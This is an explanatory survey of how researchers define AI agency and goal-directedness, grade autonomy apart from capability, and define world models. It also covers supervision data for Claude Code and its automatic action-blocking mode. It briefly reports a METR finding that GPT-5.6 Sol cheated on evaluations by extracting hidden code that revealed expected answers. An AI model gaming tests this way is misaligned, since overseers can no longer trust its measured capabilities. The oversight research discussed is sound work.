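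The fare-alert script has a much simpler graph, in which no arrow enters the script's rule. The script would keep posting even if each post caused a rush that pushed the fare up, or if the platform stopped showing the posts to anyone. The graph therefore contains no decisions and no agents. A large following would make the script an agent for Franklin and Graesser, but it would still fail this test because it never responds to the effect of its posts. A thermostat also fails, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

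The answer changes if the graph includes whoever made the system. A programmer who learned that the posts were driving up fares would rewrite the script. Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because it no longer learns. They regard this as an insight, since simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

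The booking agent's language model doesn't learn after training either, but it can read the new tool description. Depending on how one draws the graph, it has either adapted its policy or applied an unchanged policy to a new input. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that changing the context easily modifies a language model's beliefs, and that these models readily interpret a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A model could therefore respond to the announced change by role-playing, and the four steps would record this as adaptation.

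Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure gets it wrong when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, because the graph then shows them as a single agent. It would do the same for Dana and a booking agent whose goal was exactly hers.

The method is still useful for identifying what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a proposed recommender system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a user model rather than actual clicks. An earlier analysis had judged this safe because the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the company built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions and then the recommendations. An arrow therefore runs from people's susceptibility to the system's policy, so the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed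 way after all.

### Scoring how far a goal explains behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, offers a partial replacement for the earlier paper's definition. It objects that the definition never explains what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. The paper also proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, which it considers closer to Dennett's view.

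Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success from worst to best, they construct the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the accuracy with which the best of these policies predicts the system's behaviour, minus the accuracy of random guessing. For one decision with n possible actions, this is

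MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | o) − log(1/n)]

E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, o is what it observes and a is the action it takes. The policy π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so it chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the action with the highest expected utility when β is large.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

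Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In a grid where the system has to avoid a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to between two and four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because many more policies would now succeed. When their program searched for a goal instead of using the one they had set, the score stayed above 30. The system always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better.

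MEG doesn't distinguish a robot that seeks the charger from one that follows a lamp always pointing towards the charger, because it compares a goal only with random behaviour. If the robot makes the best of four moves 90% of the time, it scores about 0.95 per move, out of a possible 1.39, in either case. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in familiar conditions, and suggest combining MEG with interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*.

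They also warn against measuring a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions. Any system without randomness would get the maximum score, because someone can always invent the goal of doing exactly what it did. They say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very insightful. An observer of the booking agent should instead look at reservations in the airline's database, which the agent can affect but which are not part of it.

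In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and whether it would still want cheese it could eat only tomorrow. They also show that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable when there are two mice in the grid and each has to guess what the other will do.

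The question about the cheese is a real difficulty, but experiments can reduce it, for example by swapping the cheddar for cream cheese and seeing whether the mouse still comes. The example of the two mice shows that an exact calculation may be impractical, but it doesn't show that no answer exists. Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger argument is that a score measures how well a system fits somebody's formal model of it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the goals and variables the observer supplies.

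### Functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, take the definition from *Discovering Agents* and divide it into three conditions. A system with *functional agency* must meet all of them:

- **Action generation:** it uses information from its environment to produce actions that serve an objective.
- **Outcome model:** it represents how actions relate to outcomes.
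- **Adaptation:** when that relationship changes, it changes its behaviour so as to do as well as before or better.

A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. A thermostat reacts to the current temperature, has no outcome model of its own and cannot adapt, so Miehling and colleagues exclude it. A self-driving car keeps track of its situation, models what steering and braking will do, and adjusts to road conditions. People are at the top of each scale because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and can revise how they learn. The objective may come from outside the system, so the booking agent still has functional agency even though Dana chose the destination.

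Miehling and colleagues give language models a middling grade. Language models adapt to the conversation, but they get the lowest grade for their outcome model because they are credited only with correlations between prompts and responses. The paper bases these grades on argument, without an experiment, and the low one relies partly on studies from 2023. But a booking agent that reads that "book" now only holds a seat, and so sends "confirm", seems to use information about what its actions cause.

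The outcome model is also harder to check than the other conditions, because it is inside the system. *Discovering Agents* uses only changes in behaviour, although some proofs suggest that a system that adapts well enough must contain such a model.

### Whether agency depends on the frame

The results so far have depended on which goals the observer admits, whether they count the designer, and what they call a mechanism. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. They adopt a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They say each condition requires a prior commitment from the observer, and that the four commitments together make up a *reference frame*.

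The observer must decide whether the booking agent's **boundary** contains only the language model or also its scaffold. Whether a system **originates its actions** depends on which variables the causal graph includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already conceded. **Goals** are too easy to find, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A policy that responds differently to different inputs shows **adaptation** if any change of output counts, but is fixed if the observer considers the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The booking agent with its updated tool description is an example.

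Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Different frames often answer different questions about the same system. A thermostat already on the wall will not adjust to a reversed heater, but its manufacturer would design the next model differently. Both statements are true, and the observer can say before the test which one matters. Once the observer has also stated the variables, the candidate goals and the rival devices, another person can repeat the calculation and find a mistake in it. The tests would be useless if any frame were as good as any other, because anyone could get whatever answer they wanted. Abel and colleagues come close to saying that all frames are equally good when they call the commitments arbitrary.

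Researchers also have reasons to reject some frames. Kenton and colleagues require variables that an experimenter can measure and set. Dennett's criterion adds that the goal should help with prediction, and Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn this into a rule for choosing frames. Under that rule, the hypothesis that the fare-alert script wants to save its followers money does badly, since it wrongly predicts that the script will stop posting when its posts push fares up. The hypothesis that it wants to post whenever the fare is below $250 predicts correctly but only repeats the code, so neither hypothesis is a reason to call the script an agent.

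The tests are therefore relative, so two laboratories that used different variables could not rank their systems by score. Physicists can convert a speed measured from a moving train into one measured from the platform, but nobody has a similar conversion for agency. For example, the mouse's MEG score of 0.19 comes from a choice between two actions and the robot's 0.95 from a choice among four, and the maximum score rises with the number of options.

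### Results for language models

There is still no established method for attributing goals to language model agents, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

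The model chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. That result alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the goal or the skill. Everitt and colleagues had addressed this confusion in 2025 with a method that, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, first measured a model's abilities in controlled settings and then compared its behaviour with the best those abilities allowed. Arghal and colleagues report that the resulting measure differed from plain performance and generalised across tasks.

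Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is evidence against the model following a crude rule such as "usually go right". The model also succeeded in every run that required fetching a key to open a door.

The model did less well when the key was useless. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. (At most two of the four moves can bring it closer to any one square, so chance would give a fairly high figure.) When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of them, against 76% without a key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs that gap could be due to chance. Rather like the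 lamp, the key attracted the model whether or not it served the goal. The model may also have learned from reading about many games that keys are usually worth having, in which case picking one up is a sensible precaution.

Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, as well as plans several moves ahead. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity contained less of the map and more about the next move. Its moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found. A pure lamp-follower would not need such a map, so the probes provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot. However, a probe can also recover information that a model holds but never uses.

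These experiments changed the layout of the grid but not the effects of the moves, and *Discovering Agents* is concerned with changes in effects. An experimenter could tell the model that "up" now moves it down and see whether it reverses its commands. If it did, it would count as an agent in the paper's sense, provided the observer treats the announcement as a change in the world rather than another input to a fixed policy.

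## Grading autonomy separately from intelligence

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without a person's direction or approval. Its intelligence, in the sense of capability, is how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. An agent that is poor at its task may run for days with nobody watching, while one that does expert work may wait for a person's approval at every step. Several researchers have proposed grading autonomy and intelligence separately, but data from 2026 on how people use agents show that the distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory.

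### Intelligence as capability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) contains the best-known formal definition of intelligence in this sense. It scores a policy by the reward it would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the policy π.
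- **μ** is one environment, a complete rule for which observation and reward follow each action. The sum Σ runs over all such environments.
- **V(π, μ)** is the average total reward that the policy collects in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/32. A policy that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.225, while a policy that earns 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one scores about 0.156. With realistic programs every weight is tiny, so a high score requires good results in a great many environments.

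Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. But capability defined this way has no term for supervision. If Dana must approve each payment, her approval changes what happens after the booking agent's "book" command, so it is part of μ and the policy keeps its score. An observer who counts the approval step as part of the scaffold would disagree, because the scaffold helps determine the agent's overall policy. Comparing the capability of two models therefore requires giving them the same scaffold.

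Υ combines how well a system performs with how widely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2024), separates the two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental tasks that people can.) Its performance levels compare a system with skilled adults: "competent" means at least as good as the median, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. "Emerging" is below these, at about the level of an unskilled person. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that AlphaGo ranks as a narrow virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 were emerging.

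Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a third scale, with levels for AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. In their view, greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not require anyone to use them, so a company could use a virtuoso system as a tool.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely cited practical measures of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person:

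1. Contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

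A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. METR therefore cautions that a twelve-hour horizon does not mean an agent is permitted, or even fit, to work alone for twelve hours. The horizon also does not depend on how much freedom a customer allows, because METR's agents work through self-contained tasks without anyone to consult. A bank could use a model with a twelve-hour horizon and still forbid it to send email.

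The most recent horizons are the least certain. In March 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

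In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities as rapidly improving and harder to measure.

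The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR says performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Even within the suite, a model does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success on each task at its time horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

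OpenAI has published figures from its own research work, which the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Its agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can finish.

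Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap, since METR also considers its tasks cleaner than ordinary work, but the size of the gap is less certain. METR's contractors start with little context, so a job that takes them a day might take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code a few hours. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

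### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the user needs | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and calls on the agent for help | A request or approval before each action | Microsoft Copilot |
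| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | A way to take over the agent's work | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences or expertise | A way to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles and consequential actions | A way to approve or refuse, and to set when the agent must ask | Devin, a programming agent |
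| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays *Minecraft* |

The names can mislead. OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. "Consultant" refers to the user on this scale but to the AI on Morris and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose the level of autonomy without changing the agent's capability or its environment. They describe how, at each of the five levels, an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

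The travel company could likewise offer its booking agent at level 4 or level 5. Both versions use the same language model and the same search and booking tools. Dana asks both for a Friday flight to Seattle under $300, and both choose the 10 a.m. flight for $280 because her profile lists early departures as a dislike.

- **Dana as approver.** The model outputs the booking command, and the scaffold holds it while Dana looks at the flight and the price. If she agrees, the scaffold sends the command to the airline. If she refuses, her refusal becomes the model's next observation and the model proposes something else.
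- **Dana as observer.** The scaffold sends the command to the airline at once and records it in a log. Dana can read the log and switch the agent off, but she cannot ask it for another flight.

The two versions differ by a few lines of code in the scaffold. Suppose the company tests the model on 100 requests and it picks a suitable flight for 90 of them. That figure measures the model's capability and is the same for both versions. If customers are only observers, the service makes ten bad bookings. If they must approve each booking and they notice eight of the ten mistakes, it makes two. A tester who looked only at the final bookings in the second version would overestimate the model's capability, because customers had caught most of its mistakes.

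Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy that partly ties it back to intelligence. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a tester gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needed determines its level.

If the required rate is 95%, the observer version of the booking agent does not qualify for level 5, because it gets only 90 of 100 requests right, even though its design leaves Dana nothing to do except watch. If the company swapped in a model that got 96 right, the agent would qualify with the same permissions. The evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the definition concerns how much user involvement the developer built in.

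Some levels also require particular abilities. A level 3 agent has to recognise when the user knows something useful, and a level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A developer can put a weak model at any level, but at levels 3 and 4 it may ask for input or approval at the wrong moments.

### Four scores for one system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. They adapted their autonomy scale from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. At A.1, a system automates one task and does the rest under a person's direct oversight. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

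**Goal complexity** rises from one goal the system can pursue directly (GC.1) to many subgoals it must balance and put in order (GC.4). At GC.5, the system can generate its own goals. **Generality** rises from a single task (G.1) through a group of related tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3) to everything the human mind can do (G.5).

**Efficacy** is how much a system can change its environment. It depends on how much impact the system has and whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people.

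| Environment | No impact (the system only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a system's four scores its *agentic profile* and give four examples. The scores are their own judgements from 2025, when three of the systems were already old.

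| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Some of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 | Chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | Influences readers but cannot act online |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | Carries out long sequences of actions and can operate software |
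| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | Drives without human control but may ask for help in unusual cases |

The profiles support separate scales because the scores do not rise together. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but can do far fewer things. Waymo's car has the most autonomy of the four but is less general than either language model.

The definitions overlap, even though the scores are separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe most autonomy levels by what a system *can* do alone, which depends partly on skill. Efficacy also depends on skill, because it includes how much control a system has over outcomes. A single change may also affect both scores. While Dana has to approve each purchase, her decision comes between the agent and its effect on the world, so the environment is mediated. If the travel company removes her approval, the agent's autonomy rises and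 the environment is no longer mediated.

The new environment is hard to classify because an airline's reservation system is not a simulation, but the agent does not handle physical objects either. The matrix has no row for software that acts on other software with real consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they place mainly in a mediated environment while noting that it can also affect the world more directly by sending commands to other programs.

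### How much autonomy people give agents

A developer can design an agent for a user who acts as an approver, but actual users may not act that way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

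Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Either way, these users don't fit the five roles well. Like observers, they approve nothing, but they can stop and redirect the agent, which observers cannot do.

In *INSYTE*, a scheme for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) distinguish independence from intervention, where a system does not need a person to step in, from independence from oversight, where it does not need constant monitoring. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale for merging the two. For example, a programmer can let Claude Code run without approving its actions but still oversee it closely.

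Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

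The durations are weak evidence for an overhang of any particular size. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January as the number of users grew. Anthropic compares the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the first measures elapsed time and the second task difficulty. Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

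Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR review of Anthropic that ended in October. Staff told METR that research there advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, and less through fully autonomous contributions. This could be a case of high capability with low autonomy, or the models may still be unable to do most of the research alone, as OpenAI's completion rates suggest for its own agents.

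The model's behaviour also limits its autonomy in practice. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. An agent can ask for clarification even when its user does not require it to, and so use less autonomy than the user has granted.

The opposite can happen when approval becomes routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

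The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. But the stakes were equally low early and late in a session, so they don't explain why refusals became rarer. If Dana and other customers noticed mistakes at the testers' overall rate, they would stop one or two of the booking agent's ten bad bookings. The approver version would then be barely safer than the observer version, though its design would still put it at level 4. Feng and colleagues likewise say that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so after a simple approval pose similar risks in practice.

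Some users remove the approval step. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Others run too many agents to follow each one. iXBT reported that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen.

But approval is not always a formality. The Claude Code users who refused 3% of individual requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan lets users make one decision about a whole task, and it may be easier to judge than the fortieth command in a row. If so, the travel company should ask Dana once, about the flight and the price, and run the searches without asking.

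Anthropic's solution was to have software approve most actions. In *auto mode*, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, a second program checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the user has to approve actions again. In tests, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers.

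Whether auto mode gives Claude Code more autonomy depends on the definition of autonomy. It does under Feng and colleagues' definition, because the user is less involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as acting without external control, and they count control by another AI system as external. Under their definition, an agent under a strict automatic check may have less autonomy than one whose user approves nearly everything.

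### Whether the scores can be added

Adding up the levels in a profile does not give a meaningful measure of how "agentic" a system is, because the levels are ordinal. They put systems in order without measuring how far apart they are. The totals would be 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for Waymo's car, but nothing shows that the step from G.2 to G.3, for example, is as large as the step from A.3 to A.4.

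Someone could renumber the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, because each step opens up many more tasks. Claude would then have 15 points and Waymo's car 14, although neither the order of the levels nor the systems had changed. A ranking that depends on how the levels are numbered cannot be trusted.

Comparing systems one dimension at a time avoids the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, so Claude ranks higher however one numbers the levels. By the same rule, Claude and Waymo's car both rank above AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs can't be ranked, because each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

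The efficacy matrix already contains a sum of this kind. If one numbers the three active levels of impact 1, 2 and 3 and the environments 0, 1 and 2, every score above E.0 is the sum of the two numbers, so complete control of a simulation and a constrained effect on the physical world both receive E.3. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend only basic controls for agents confined to simulations and comprehensive safety measures for those that can affect the physical world, and a regulator who saw only the score would not know which to apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and say its weights may need adjustment.

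They also suggest replacing some ranks with measured quantities. For efficacy, they mention *empowerment*, which measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it senses later. But a program with full control of a video game could have high empowerment and no effect on anyone's life. For goal complexity, they suggest the length of the tasks a system can complete, as in METR's time horizons. Unlike ranks, hours are evenly spaced, but an eight-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a four-hour one.

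Porter and colleagues address the limits of existing scales by adding dimensions. They object most strongly to schemes that give a system one overall level. A level 3 car, for example, has a person ready to take over, while a level 3 ship under one maritime scheme does not. The car industry has also resorted to labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". INSYTE has eight dimensions with six levels each, giving 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) combinations. The table applies INSYTE to the removal of Dana's approval.

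| Category | Dimensions | Change when Dana no longer approves |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Underspecification (how little of the method the designers spelled out); adaptiveness | None |
| Functionality | Breadth; depth | None |
| Operating environment | Diversity; dynamism (how often and how fast it changes) | None |
| Operational independence | From intervention; from oversight | Independence from intervention rises |

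INSYTE isolates the change better than the four-part profile, partly because it leaves out efficacy, which might also change in the profile. None of INSYTE's eight dimensions measures how much damage a system could do, so agents with spending limits of $300 and $300,000 could receive identical scores.

Porter and colleagues plot the scores on a radar chart, with one axis for each dimension, to provide an immediate summary of a system's "overall capability". They give no dimension priority over the others, and they don't add the scores. But a reader who judges a system by the size of its shape is in effect combining the scores into one number, and that number is worse than a sum because it depends on the order of the axes. On a chart with four axes, a system with two scores of 5 and two of 0 covers an area of 12.5 if the fives are next to each other. If they are on opposite sides, the shape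 is a line with zero area.

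## What counts as a world model

The travel company's fare predictor takes no actions, so it has no autonomy to grade. It counts as a world model because it predicts how its environment changes. But researchers disagree about whether a world model's predictions must also depend on actions, whether they must be pictures, text or something more abstract, and whether a system that predicts well must also represent the world correctly internally.

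### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, which let a person try out an action before taking it. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea through Conant and Ashby's 1970 work in control theory and Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 research on planning. Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Fikes and Nilsson wrote their model by hand, listing each action with its conditions and effects.

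In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber had a neural network learn the model instead. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), he gave a controller an additional module, called the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

David Ha and Schmidhuber revived this design with larger networks in *World Models* (2018). In their agent, one network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list from the current list and action, and a small controller chose the actions. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, reports that for a car-racing game, the training data came from 10,000 runs of random driving and the controller had only 867 adjustable numbers.

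Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the network's predictions of a version of the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the controller then worked in the real game without further training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the experiment under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". A controller trained this way learns whatever scores well in the model, so it can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

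### Encode, predict, compare

Planning with a world model takes four steps, which one can write in Zidan and colleagues' notation:

1. **Encode.** The model turns the history of observations and actions, h, into an estimate of the current state: s ~ q(s | h).
2. **Predict.** Given that state and a possible action a, it gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward: p(s', o', r | s, a).
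3. **Roll forward.** It treats the predicted state as the new starting point, adds the next action in the plan, and predicts again.
4. **Compare.** A separate rule picks the plan with the best predicted result.

We can do this by hand with the invented fares from the first section ($200 when low, $300 when high). The fare is low today, and the company orders ten seats for a tour group. Dana wants to join the same flight but can't confirm until tomorrow, so the company will buy her seat either tomorrow or the day after. After an order that size, the chance of a low fare tomorrow is 0.1.

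- **Buy tomorrow.** The average price is 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $300 = $290.
- **Buy the day after.** A low fare stays low with a probability of 0.7, and a high one falls with a probability of 0.2. The chance of a low fare on the second day is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the average price is $275.
- **Look tomorrow, then decide.** If the company buys at a low fare and otherwise waits a day, it pays 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $280 = $272 on average.

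Now suppose the forecaster had learned only from days without orders and did not account for the company's own purchases. It would predict an average of $230 tomorrow and $245 the day after. The company would buy Dana's seat tomorrow and pay $290 on average, when waiting would have cost $275. The forecaster could be accurate about every day without orders and still lead the company to the wrong choice on the day it buys. This is the main reason for requiring a world model to take actions into account.

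Mistakes also accumulate when a model uses its own predictions as input. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) tests whether predictions remain usable as the number of steps grows. It describes one way they fail, called state aliasing, in which a model represents different real situations as nearly the same. A fare predictor that recorded only today's price would not distinguish a flight with two seats left from one with eighty if both had the same price, although their fares may soon diverge. Some reinforcement learning methods limit these errors by predicting only a few steps ahead.

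### Four rival definitions

The **reinforcement learning** definition is the narrowest. Zidan and colleagues describe a world model as a learned transition function, T(s' | s, a), together with a predictor of rewards. This definition does not specify how much detail the state contains. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, predicts only the quantities used in planning.

Video generation has given "world model" a looser meaning. *A Step Toward World Models*, a robotics survey by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), reports that the chip company NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos of it. Other researchers the survey covers accept a video model only if its output depends on actions. That would exclude a program that only continues a clip, however realistically.

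The computer scientist Yann LeCun prefers **latent prediction**, in which a network predicts an abstract summary of the future rather than every pixel. A travel model of this kind would track supply and demand without predicting which adverts appear beside the search results. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory accepts that predicting exact pixels is the wrong goal, but argues that reconstructing an image from a summary is a good way to find out what the summary has lost.

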